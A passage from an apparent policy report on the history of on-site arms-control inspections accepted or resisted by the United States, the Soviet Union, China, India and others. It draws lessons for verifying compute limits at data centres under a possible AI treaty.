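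The missile inspections outlived the Soviet Union but gradually ended. INF inspections stopped on schedule in 2001. The Americans left Votkinsk in December 2009, when START I expired, and New START did not provide for resident inspectors. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and gave notice in February 2019 that it was leaving the INF Treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated, but suggests it may have felt the military balance had shifted against it since 1987.

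New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, more than two years before Russia refused to resume them. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, the United States and Russia lost their last treaty right to inspect each other's nuclear forces.

Critics of arms control used to say that rivals can agree to it only when they get along well enough not to need it. Perkovich replies that agreements and good relations strengthen each other. The record partly supports this. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk through the wars in Kosovo and Georgia, but Russia refused to resume inspections after it invaded Ukraine, even though they had been routine for three decades.

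### How far one reversal can be generalised

After forty years of refusals, Moscow accepted intrusive inspections within 20 months of the beginning of 1985. An observer relying on that record would have predicted more refusals. The geography and most of the military secrets were the same in 1986 as in 1983, but a small group's judgment of how much those secrets mattered had changed. A long record of refusal is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks, particularly in a country where a few people decide.

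A new leader was not enough, however. Soviet leaders also changed in 1953, 1964, 1982 and 1984, and none of them let foreign inspectors into Soviet missile bases. Gorbachev had unusual views and the power to act on them, the economy was weak, and the United States had something he wanted removed. Because these conditions occurred together, this one case cannot show which of them were necessary. It also cannot show how long a confident, growing power would tolerate such inspections, because the Soviet Union broke up three and a half years after they began.

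The INF inspectors also had an unusually simple question to answer, which was whether an object was big enough to be a banned missile, so the two sides could agree not to inspect anything smaller. The size of a computer reveals little about what it is doing, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Even if a Chinese or American leader were as willing as Gorbachev to accept inspections, inspectors in a data centre would still need an equally narrow question to answer.

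## American resistance to inspections at home

While Gorbachev was overruling his generals, the American government found that it was reluctant to have Soviet inspectors on its own territory. It had been asking for on-site inspection since 1946, and for most of that time it could count on the Soviet Union to refuse. From 1987, American agencies, companies and senators had to consider what inspectors would see in the United States, and they objected to inspectors seeing much of it.

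### Anywhere, at any time

On 12 March 1987, American negotiators proposed that either side could inspect, at short notice and without the host's right to refuse, any site where it suspected the other of hiding missiles banned by the planned INF Treaty. The plan would also have placed about 200 Soviet officials at six to 14 American missile facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* quotes an official as saying that the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters. The official expected both sides to show restraint, because Washington would then ask to see the KGB's.

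Doubts about inspections at home surfaced within days. The secretary of state, George Shultz, said of verification that "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) also quoted Senator Pete Wilson of California, a state with many defence plants, who expected "a hellish problem". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, was calmer, arguing that the United States, as the more open society, would learn more from inspections than it gave away.

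Sources differ on how far Moscow accepted the plan. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting it and were willing to go further. But according to a secret American history of the talks, which the CIA later released, the Soviet draft treaty of 27 April left out inspections of suspect sites, although it covered American bases in other countries and private factories working for the government. By June Moscow was demanding access to every American base abroad. Moscow had not agreed to the American text, but Washington could no longer count on the Soviets to refuse.

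Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987) reported that in early August the national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, admitted that the intelligence agencies were divided over allowing Soviet inspectors into American factories, and that some wanted exemptions. Later that month Reagan agreed to scale back the inspections the United States was seeking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*, the main objectors were the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the Department of Energy, which builds nuclear weapons. They wanted no challenge inspections wherever visitors might see intelligence equipment or weapon technology. Britain and West Germany did not want Soviet inspectors near their own sensitive bases.

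Companies' views are harder to establish. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors "tramping through a Martin-Marietta missile facility" had infuriated the department's staff, but that complaint came from the government, not the company. Senator Dale Bumpers had warned in March that Soviet inspectors could not enter private plants without a new law, but Pentagon officials doubted this.

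The administration's public explanation was that Gorbachev had agreed in July to abolish these missiles worldwide, which would leave no legal factories or launch sites to inspect. A total ban justified fewer inspections of declared sites, but challenge inspections were meant for undeclared sites, where the ban would not make hidden missiles any easier to find. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that opposition from the agencies and allies was the main reason and the Soviet concession was secondary.

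The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) reproduces a December 1987 speech by Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser. Nitze said that only inspections anywhere and at any time would offer any hope of guaranteeing that no missile was hidden, but that it was not in American interests to give Soviet inspectors the same right. He also argued that a secret stock would have little military value, because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles or train troops to use them without the Americans noticing.

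According to Time, some hard-liners supported the March proposal because they expected it to make Moscow reject the treaty. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of what Washington would have accepted. In August the Americans dropped its demand for permanent inspectors at missile factories, but in October the Soviets themselves proposed the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, and Washington opened the plant at Magna in return.

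### From the 1984 draft to the Senate vote

The United States retreated more slowly on chemical weapons. In April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have let inspectors into suspected sites with no right of refusal. According to a U.S. Army article, the draft covered only places controlled by the host's government, although people came to describe it as inspection anywhere, at any time. The Soviet state owned its whole chemical industry, while most American plants were private, so the draft would have exposed far more Soviet sites than American ones.

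By the end of 1987 Moscow had accepted mandatory challenge inspections in principle, as Nitze noted with approval in the same speech. Washington then spent several years reviewing the subject without producing a detailed position on how they would work. In a May 1991 statement held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, President Bush promised new measures for inspecting suspect sites. The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* observed that the United States was partly removing obstacles it had created, since other countries had never been as keen on the 1984 plan. That July, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, the United States proposed a new text with Britain, Australia and Japan. It relied on managed access, a British idea, and gave the host much more control over what inspectors saw.

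*The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper critical of the treaty from the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists the retreat among the American concessions that put the talks "on the fast track". The final convention combined managed access with challenge inspections that the host could not refuse.

On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The convention took effect five days later. The Senate attached 28 conditions. One forbade inspectors to send samples out of the country, and another required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that the site's owner opposed.

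### What the 1998 law lets the president refuse

In October 1998 the U.S. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which put both conditions into law. Section 307 of the act also lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after deciding that it might threaten national security. The convention does not allow such refusals. The power covers both routine and challenge inspections, at private factories as well as military bases, and the section does not require the president to offer inspectors anything in exchange. Section 307 remains in the U.S. Code.

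A president who used section 307 to stop a challenge inspection would therefore be acting lawfully at home while breaking the treaty.

Section 304 prohibits anyone from transferring samples collected during an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. This would seldom matter, since inspectors bring their own equipment and can usually analyse samples at the site. But if a result was in doubt, the convention would let them send samples to certified laboratories elsewhere. Some American laboratories have been certified, so the tests could still take place, but the accusing government would have to trust an American laboratory to test evidence against the United States.

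Under section 305, the owner of a private site may withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, it mainly has to show that the convention covers the site and that the inspectors chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, it needs probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A foreign government's suspicion might not be enough, especially if it came from intelligence that the accuser would not show to an American judge. Section 305 is easier to reconcile with the treaty than section 307, because the convention's annex lets hosts consider constitutional limits on searches when they grant access.

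The refusal power survived partly by accident. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises Congress, explains that a Senate committee added it along with the ban on exporting samples. Supporters of the convention voted for the bill expecting to soften both provisions when the House and Senate reconciled their versions, but Congress instead added the bill unchanged to a huge spending law.

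Critics worried mostly about the example this set. Before the law passed, the arms control researcher Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes" by turning away inspectors whom Washington had asked for. They would learn that a state can join a treaty with strict inspections and then excuse itself from the strictest part. Events have not really tested this prediction. No party demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no government could have refused one by citing American law.

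Smithson also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspection rules. The agencies had resisted the president's plan in 1987, but in 1998 the resistance came from members of Congress, who wanted more protection than the agencies had asked for. An American president who won over the security agencies might therefore still face resistance in Congress to an AI treaty.

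### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States could not support the draft and that no changes would make it work. According to USINFO (2001), a government news service, Mahley said the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

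These two complaints are in tension. On routine visits, the draft let the host decide how much to show, which protected secrets but made a visit unlikely to expose a weapons programme. Both complaints could still be true of biology, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. Visitors might learn a great deal about the vaccine without finding out whether the host was complying.

The trade association for American drug companies, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, opposed routine visits by weapons inspectors but would accept investigations backed by evidence of a violation. The companies feared losing details of their manufacturing processes and the microbes they had engineered to make drugs. A rival can grow its own supply from a few living cells, so a production microbe, like the weights of an AI model and unlike a missile, is easy to copy once stolen.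 The companies also thought a visit could damage a firm's reputation even if the inspectors found nothing.

Several governments ran practice inspections in the 1990s. British officials held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant and concluded that managed access could protect commercial secrets. However, a friendly team is a poor test of what a hostile one would try to learn. In 1994 Russian experts toured Pfizer plants in return for Western visits to former Soviet laboratories, and the tour reportedly hardened the American drug industry's opposition.

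The government had secrets of its own to protect. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a genetically modified strain of anthrax. Officials said both projects were for defence, but inspectors would have had reason to ask about them. It is unclear whether secrecy about defensive research caused the rejection. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls among the reasons the negotiations failed.

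### The exclusion for nuclear sites

The United States wrote an exception for national security into its agreement with the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, as a recognised nuclear power, to accept the agency's inspectors, but President Johnson offered to accept them in 1967 to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

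The resulting agreement, which took effect in 1980, opens American nuclear facilities to inspection except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. The American government decides which facilities to exclude, gives the agency a list of the rest, and can later remove facilities from the list. The agency may choose any site on the list but has usually inspected only a few, because its limited budget is better spent in countries that are not supposed to have nuclear weapons.

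An additional protocol, in force for the United States since 2009, gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but it also widens the national security exclusion. The United States can now refuse any access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations and information associated with them. It can also insist on managed access at the sensitive sites it does open.

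The other side agreed to this exclusion, so using it breaks no promise, whereas a refusal under section 307 does. It also does little harm to verification, because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons and inspectors do not need to search for hidden ones. The same clause would weaken verification much more in an AI agreement that bound the United States to a compute threshold. If one intelligence agency rented space in a data centre, the government could declare the whole building off limits, and China would have no way of knowing whether a forbidden training run was taking place there.

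### Telling the motives apart

American officials have often given several reasons at once for limiting inspections, but these call for different remedies. The fear of exposing military secrets was clearly genuine in 1987, because the agencies embarrassed the president by raising it. Negotiators dealt with it by listing the sites that inspectors could visit. In his message to the Senate, Reagan explained that the INF inspections were designed to protect forces and intelligence facilities that the treaty did not cover (Federation of American Scientists, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*).

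American industries differed over whether to accept inspections that could expose trade secrets. Chemical companies supported the chemical convention because it would eventually have restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. Drug companies had no comparable reason to want the biological protocol. Congress addressed the risk that inspectors would leak chemical companies' secrets partly through compensation. Under the 1998 act, a firm can sue the American government if inspectors disclose its confidential information. Once the firm has shown initial evidence of a leak, the government has to disprove it. If the government has to pay, it must impose sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector responsible and bar that person's spouse and young children from the country. Compensation would help an AI developer less if its model weights reached a rival government,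 because the loss could be enormous and would be irreversible.

The Fourth Amendment protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. But in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors could enter a workplace against the owner's wishes if they had a warrant, and that they could get one without evidence of a particular violation. Congress followed that model for routine chemical inspections. Private companies own most of the large American data centres, so an AI treaty would need a similar law. That law could probably allow routine visits, but a sudden search based on a foreign accusation would be much harder to arrange.

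The oldest objection to inspections, raised by both supporters and opponents of arms control, is that they may not catch cheats. Michael Krepon, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in 1987 that inspectors could "open a lot of secret doors" and still not know whether they had found every weapon. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* made a similar argument about poison gas, since fertiliser and pesticide factories use many of the same chemicals. This objection may be right, but it justifies keeping inspectors out only if their visits also do harm. It can also be self-fulfilling, because each restriction adopted to protect secrets makes inspections less likely to find anything.

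### What the country has accepted

Defenders of the American record can point to the thousands of hours that foreign inspectors have spent at American sites. The INF Treaty opened five weapons facilities in the western United States to Soviet inspectors, along with another 26 bases and factories in the eastern states and Western Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* described a full rehearsal held at an Alabama missile depot before the first Soviet team arrived. The two sides together carried out more than 230 inspections in the treaty's first year.

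Companies coped better than the warnings of 1987 suggested. General Dynamics, which had made a banned cruise missile, had to admit Soviet teams to a factory complex in San Diego at four hours' notice. George Roos, the executive in charge, took Russian lessons and decided to treat the inspectors as honoured guests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*, the company gave them swordfish and San Diego Zoo T-shirts. The factory kept working during two of the first three visits.

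The United States also accepted foreign inspections under other treaties. International inspectors monitored the destruction of American chemical weapons until the work was completed in July 2023. American and Russian teams carried out a combined 328 inspections under New START. Russian aircraft flew over Washington under the Open Skies Treaty, which let Russia photograph any part of the United States from the air, at limited resolution, from 2002 until the United States withdrew in 2020.

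The defenders' best argument is that Washington has mostly kept to the inspections it agreed to, and that negotiating limits before signing a treaty is not cheating. Section 307 is an exception, though no president has had occasion to use it against a challenge inspection. But nearly all on-site inspections were at sites the United States had listed in advance, where inspectors were looking for something specific. There is much less evidence that it would accept a surprise search of an unlisted site. For AI, routine visits to declared data centres are therefore a far more realistic request than a right to search any building China suspects.

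## China's record with foreign inspectors

China has hosted more inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention than any other country, but no arms control treaty in force has ever let the United States send its own inspectors there. This record may mean that China accepts inspection when it is multilateral and applies to everyone, and resists it when it comes from a rival or carries an accusation. If so, an international inspectorate might get into Chinese data centres that American inspectors could not enter. A less flattering reading is that China joins only where inspectors will see little that matters, in which case even an international inspectorate would get little access to the important data centres.

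### Civil nuclear plants

China joined the IAEA in 1984. In September 1985 it surprised the agency's annual conference by offering to open some of its civil nuclear plants to inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* noted that the other four acknowledged nuclear powers had already done so. The resulting agreement took effect in 1989. Like the American agreement, it is voluntary and covers only the plants that the host country chooses to list.

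According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the list now has 30 facilities, including power reactors, research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant. The agency has also used the arrangement to improve its methods, for example by selecting a new type of Chinese gas-cooled reactor and working out with China how to inspect it.

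The agency's 1997 model for an additional protocol provides for "complementary access", or visits to check for nuclear work that a state has not declared. China's version came into force on 28 March 2002, before that of any other nuclear power. But *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) found that China had removed every article on complementary access, along with the articles on wide-area environmental sampling and on describing the buildings at each site. The remaining duties cover only dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and those countries often report the same dealings themselves.

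Like China, Russia removed complementary access from its protocol, while Britain and France kept it. The United States accepted the whole model protocol, subject to a national security exclusion. Uribe and colleagues conclude that the Chinese and Russian protocols are more useful as statements of cooperation than as sources of information.

China broke no promise, since its arrangement with the agency is voluntary. Still, the protocol is the best evidence for the less flattering interpretation, because China kept inspectors out even though they would have been international and nobody was accusing it of anything.

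### Seven hundred chemical inspections

By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian factories, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). That is about 18 factory inspections a year since the convention took effect in 1997. The other inspections include visits to sites holding chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War. China has its own reason to welcome these visits because it wants Japan to destroy the weapons faster.

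The total reflects the size of the Chinese chemical industry as well as the government's willingness to accept inspections. China has declared more industrial sites than any other member, and the convention sets the number of visits by formula, with a ceiling of 20 a year in each country for most kinds of plant. At these plants inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. These are real inspections of working factories, but they don't show how much access China would allow at a military laboratory.

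The convention's challenge inspections could provide that test, because they can reach any site in the country. China accepted them, but when it signed in January 1993, it warned other members not to abuse them. Its acceptance is the strongest evidence against the idea that China joins agreements only when they expose little, although the commitment is only on paper. The US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, but the United States has never demanded a challenge inspection there.

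### Votes and intelligence in the test ban talks

In the summer of 1993 the United States said it had intelligence that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until Saudi officials searched it at the port of Dammam, with American experts advising them. They found none of the chemicals, but Washington refused to apologise.

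Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests began in Geneva a few months later. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report sympathetic to Beijing, names the possible abuse of on-site inspections as one of two issues on which China held out longest. (The other was which countries had to join before the treaty took effect.)

The argument over inspections was partly about how the treaty's 51-member Executive Council would vote on them. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it, while China wanted each one to need approval from two thirds of the council, or 34 members. In the final weeks of the talks in 1996, they settled on 30 votes to approve an inspection. Because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, 18 members could have blocked an inspection under China's rule. Blocking one takes 22 members under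 the final rule and would have taken 26 if approval needed only a simple majority.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless its opponents win a vote to stop it. Within four years of accepting that rule, China was insisting that under a nuclear test ban, the accusing country should have to win a vote before an inspection could go ahead. The Yinhe affair may have contributed to this change, but so may the prospect of test-ban inspectors going to China's nuclear test site.

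China also objected to letting governments request an inspection on the basis of their own intelligence. Few countries had spy satellites, and those that did could choose what to reveal. Under the compromise, a request may rest on data from the treaty's international monitoring stations, on technical intelligence that a state has gathered in line with international law, or on both. This allows satellite images but not reports from human spies. When it signed the treaty, China declared that it opposed any use of espionage to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* reports that China and Russia have also opposed the IAEA's use of information from third parties.

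None of these rules has ever been in force, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and neither China nor the United States has done so. China says it supports early entry into force, but for now nobody can demand to inspect its test site.

China has been more willing to accept monitoring instruments. It agreed to host 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, which would help outsiders detect explosions in China as well as elsewhere. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that China has finished all but one station. But the treaty organisation certified the first Chinese stations only in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty, and had certified six by April 2026.

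These stations have since been useful to Beijing. In February 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded to a US accusation that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in June 2020 by saying that the international network had detected nothing consistent with one. That doesn't prove there was no test, because the network could miss a very small or well-muffled explosion. But it shows that a government wary of inspectors can come to value an impartial monitor that might clear it of an accusation.

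### Openness about intentions

China's nuclear forces are closed to foreign inspectors. The government argues that openness should be voluntary and suited to each country's circumstances, and its State Council Information Office has said that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". On this view, China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first matters more than a count of its warheads. In April 2026, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to declare that no transparency measure suits everyone, in its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document*.

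The military case for secrecy is stronger for a small force than for a large one. Suppose one country has 20 long-range missiles, another has 400, and an attacker can destroy any missile it has located nine times out of ten. (The figures are invented, but China had only about 20 missiles able to reach most of the United States in the 1990s.) If the attacker has located every missile, the larger force will have about 40 left to retaliate with, while the smaller will have about two and a 12 per cent chance of having none. If the smaller force can hide half its missiles, it will keep about 11. Even publishing a total without locations would do some harm, because an attacker could use the total to check whether it had found every missile.

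This is a severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. It was a good argument when China's force was tiny, but it is weaker now. SIPRI put the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025, against about 3,700 in the American military stockpile, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos that commercial satellites can photograph. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* reports that one analyst, Wu, expects this expansion to push China towards a new approach to arms control. Official policy has not yet changed in that way. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought detailed openness about the arsenal was never likely.

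Intentions are also hard to inspect, so a rival that doubts China's promise not to strike first will look at its missiles instead, and China chooses what to show of those. In September 2025 it paraded its land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time, without saying how many it had. In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant inside a mountain at Chongqing, which it had abandoned before completion and which has been open to tourists since 2010.

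China has taken the same attitude toward Washington. In 2020 the American arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, proposed limiting all Chinese, Russian and American warheads, including those in storage. The Japan Times (2020) noted that this would require very intrusive verification, and quoted the analyst Tong Zhao as saying that China saw the American push as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile". China still says it is unfair and unrealistic to expect it to join such talks before the United States and Russia make deep cuts.

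Smaller steps have not fared much better. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who ran the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments, which test warhead materials without a nuclear chain reaction. Observers would use radiation detectors to confirm that there had been no nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. In July 2024 China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump claimed "a very positive response" on denuclearisation, but the Chinese foreign minister's account of the visit did not mention nuclear arms control (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*).

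China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports research on verifying nuclear disarmament but says that states should not develop verification measures apart from specific treaties. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said much the same in 1948. A government that holds this view may be reluctant to agree on how to inspect data centres before it knows what limits on AI a treaty would set.

### The laboratory audits of 2021

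In July 2021 the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, proposed a second phase of research into the origins of COVID-19, including audits of laboratories and research institutes in the area where doctors had identified the first cases. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan within a week, objecting that it treated a breach of laboratory rules by China as a leading hypothesis. Earlier that year, a joint team of international and Chinese experts had visited Wuhan, including laboratories there.

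The WHO had no right to inspect, so China broke no treaty by refusing its request. The proposal had no agreed rules on what auditors could see, and no other country faced the same audits, which made it harder to accept. Admitting the auditors would also have looked like conceding that the suspicion was reasonable. In August China's ambassador in Geneva asked the WHO to investigate two American laboratories as well.

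Of these cases, this one best fits the first reading, because China had accepted a WHO visit and refused when the visit came with an accusation. It also fits the second, since only the Chinese government knows what an audit of laboratory records would have exposed. Outsiders cannot tell from a refusal whether the motive was wounded pride or concealment, which is one reason refusals damage trust so much.

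China does not object to targeted inspections of other countries. Its 2026 working paper calls for stronger international verification of Japan's nuclear activities. It also calls for neighbouring countries to keep taking part in independent sampling of the water Japan is releasing from the Fukushima nuclear plant.

### Access outside the universal treaties

China's 1997 agreement with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan is one of a few cases that fit neither reading neatly. It limited troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders and let each side inspect the other's forces there. The inspections were not part of any universal treaty. China was on good terms with all four countries by then and had much to gain from settling the old Soviet frontier. The Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* is probably right that China's preference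 for UN forums limits its interest in smaller arrangements, but the preference is not absolute.

China also has some history of technical cooperation with the United States. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published by the Safe AI Forum, draws on past cooperation for lessons on checking AI commitments and considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Their nuclear weapons laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, when American and Chinese scientists worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, which they demonstrated at an institute near Beijing in 1998. The programme collapsed the next year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed in a less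 sensitive area, at a joint training centre that opened in Beijing in 2016. Shih and colleagues caution that any workable arrangement for AI will need further research and testing, and the involvement of both governments and industry.

The most instructive exception comes from finance. For more than a decade China refused to let American regulators examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Then a 2020 American law put around 200 of these companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges. China gave way to this open pressure in August 2022 and granted its rival access under a bilateral agreement. American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong going through audit files.

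Two weeks before the deal, however, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, perhaps partly to keep their files away from the Americans. Together with the stripped-down nuclear protocol, this suggests that Beijing cares more about what inspectors would see than about who sends them, although an accusation makes any visit harder to accept. If a future AI agreement opened commercial data centres to inspection, China might well agree but move its most sensitive computing elsewhere first. Enforcing a compute threshold would then require finding those other sites. To do so, the United States would have to rely largely on its own intelligence, which is the kind of evidence China least wants used against it.

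## Unequal inspections and the demand for reciprocity

In 2021, the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in China that no other country faced. Governments have long objected to such one-sided checks. An inspection arrangement is reciprocal if every party accepts the inspections it may demand of others, and discriminatory if some parties must accept inspections that others are exempt from. About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although it is openly discriminatory.

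The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA inspect all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty promises these members access to civil nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. It doesn't require the five to accept any inspections, so they choose what inspectors may see.

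### Reassuring Japan and West Germany

Industrial countries without nuclear weapons had the most to lose from these terms. They were building nuclear industries to compete with those of the nuclear powers, and they feared that inspectors would take commercial secrets while their competitors' plants stayed closed to inspection. Von Baeckmann writes in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* that they also expected inspections to add to their costs. President Johnson's offer in December 1967 to open American civil plants to inspection was meant to answer these concerns, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Soviet Union did not follow until 1985.

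Japan also wanted to be treated like its West European competitors, which already had a regional inspectorate, Euratom. In May 1968 Japan's UN ambassador, Tsuruoka, said his country expected the same standards to apply to all states without nuclear weapons, including those with a regional system (Australia's Department of External Affairs, 1968).

An IAEA committee met 82 times in 1970 and 1971 to settle what inspectors could do. West Germany's representative, Ungerer, recalled in *Safeguards* that several states with large nuclear industries would not ratify the treaty until they were satisfied with the result. The IAEA's model agreement limits intrusion in several ways. The host keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and inspectors check them with independent measurements. Inspectors normally measure at agreed "strategic points" along the flow of material, so much of the machinery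 in between can stay out of sight. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must be willing to study especially sensitive designs on the host's premises and leave them there. The host can also object to individual inspectors, and it can withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine, without revealing secrets about those uses.

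Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, thought that inspections should deter cheating rather than catch it "red-handed", and that "complete equality of treatment" mattered most. But the rules that reassured Japan and West Germany also kept inspectors focused on declared material. Iraq, a treaty member, came close to building a bomb through undeclared work while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Baker says this failure persuaded governments to strengthen the system greatly.

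The offers to open civil plants did very little to make inspections equal. Von Baeckmann reports that in 1986 the IAEA spent about 900 working days inspecting four nuclear powers and about 7,400 inspecting states without nuclear weapons, although those four had more than half of the world's power reactors. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, attributes the gap mainly to cost. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that covering the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the agency's whole programme at the time.

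The gesture still seems to have helped. Von Baeckmann, who worked for the agency, has no doubt that it made inspection easier for other states to accept, and cites the declaration West Germany made when it signed the treaty. Ungerer wrote that the new rules had dispelled most of the industrial states' fears. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. But both relied on American military protection, so they had reasons that other countries lacked to accept an unequal treaty.

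### India's objection

India had no such protection, and China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. Indian diplomats attacked the treaty as discriminatory, partly because it imposed inspection only on states without nuclear weapons. One of them, Jain, asked why the nuclear powers would not at least accept inspection of their own peaceful plants, according to *Memorandum from McKeown to Plimsoll*.

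Officials gave this complaint less weight in private. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top secret note, Husain (1968) called the American and British offers "illusory", because a government could hide anything under the guise of a weapons programme, but advised mentioning the inspection issue "only lightly", since pressing it would mostly embarrass the Soviet Union. The note described another Indian argument, that the treaty let the nuclear powers go on building bombs, as "purely tactical".

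Still, the resentment of unequal treatment was real. Nine days later another secret note, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968), compared the decision with India's refusal to sign the peace treaty with Japan, which India had considered "unequal and discriminatory". Indian officials seem to have minded their country's rank in the treaty more than the inspectors, and keeping open the option of a bomb probably mattered to them at least as much as rank.

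India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Two years later a minister, Panja, still told Parliament in *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* that lasting agreements had to rest on "equality and non-discrimination". But as part of a nuclear deal with the United States, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to the IAEA but kept the other eight closed. This is close to the privilege it had condemned in 1968. A government that complains about unequal inspections may accept them once they favor it.

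### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina also stayed out of the NPT. Brazil saw the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Both countries were under military rule for much of the 1970s and early 1980s, and each built an advanced nuclear programme that worried the other and the United States. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, under which each country's specialists inspect the other's plants.

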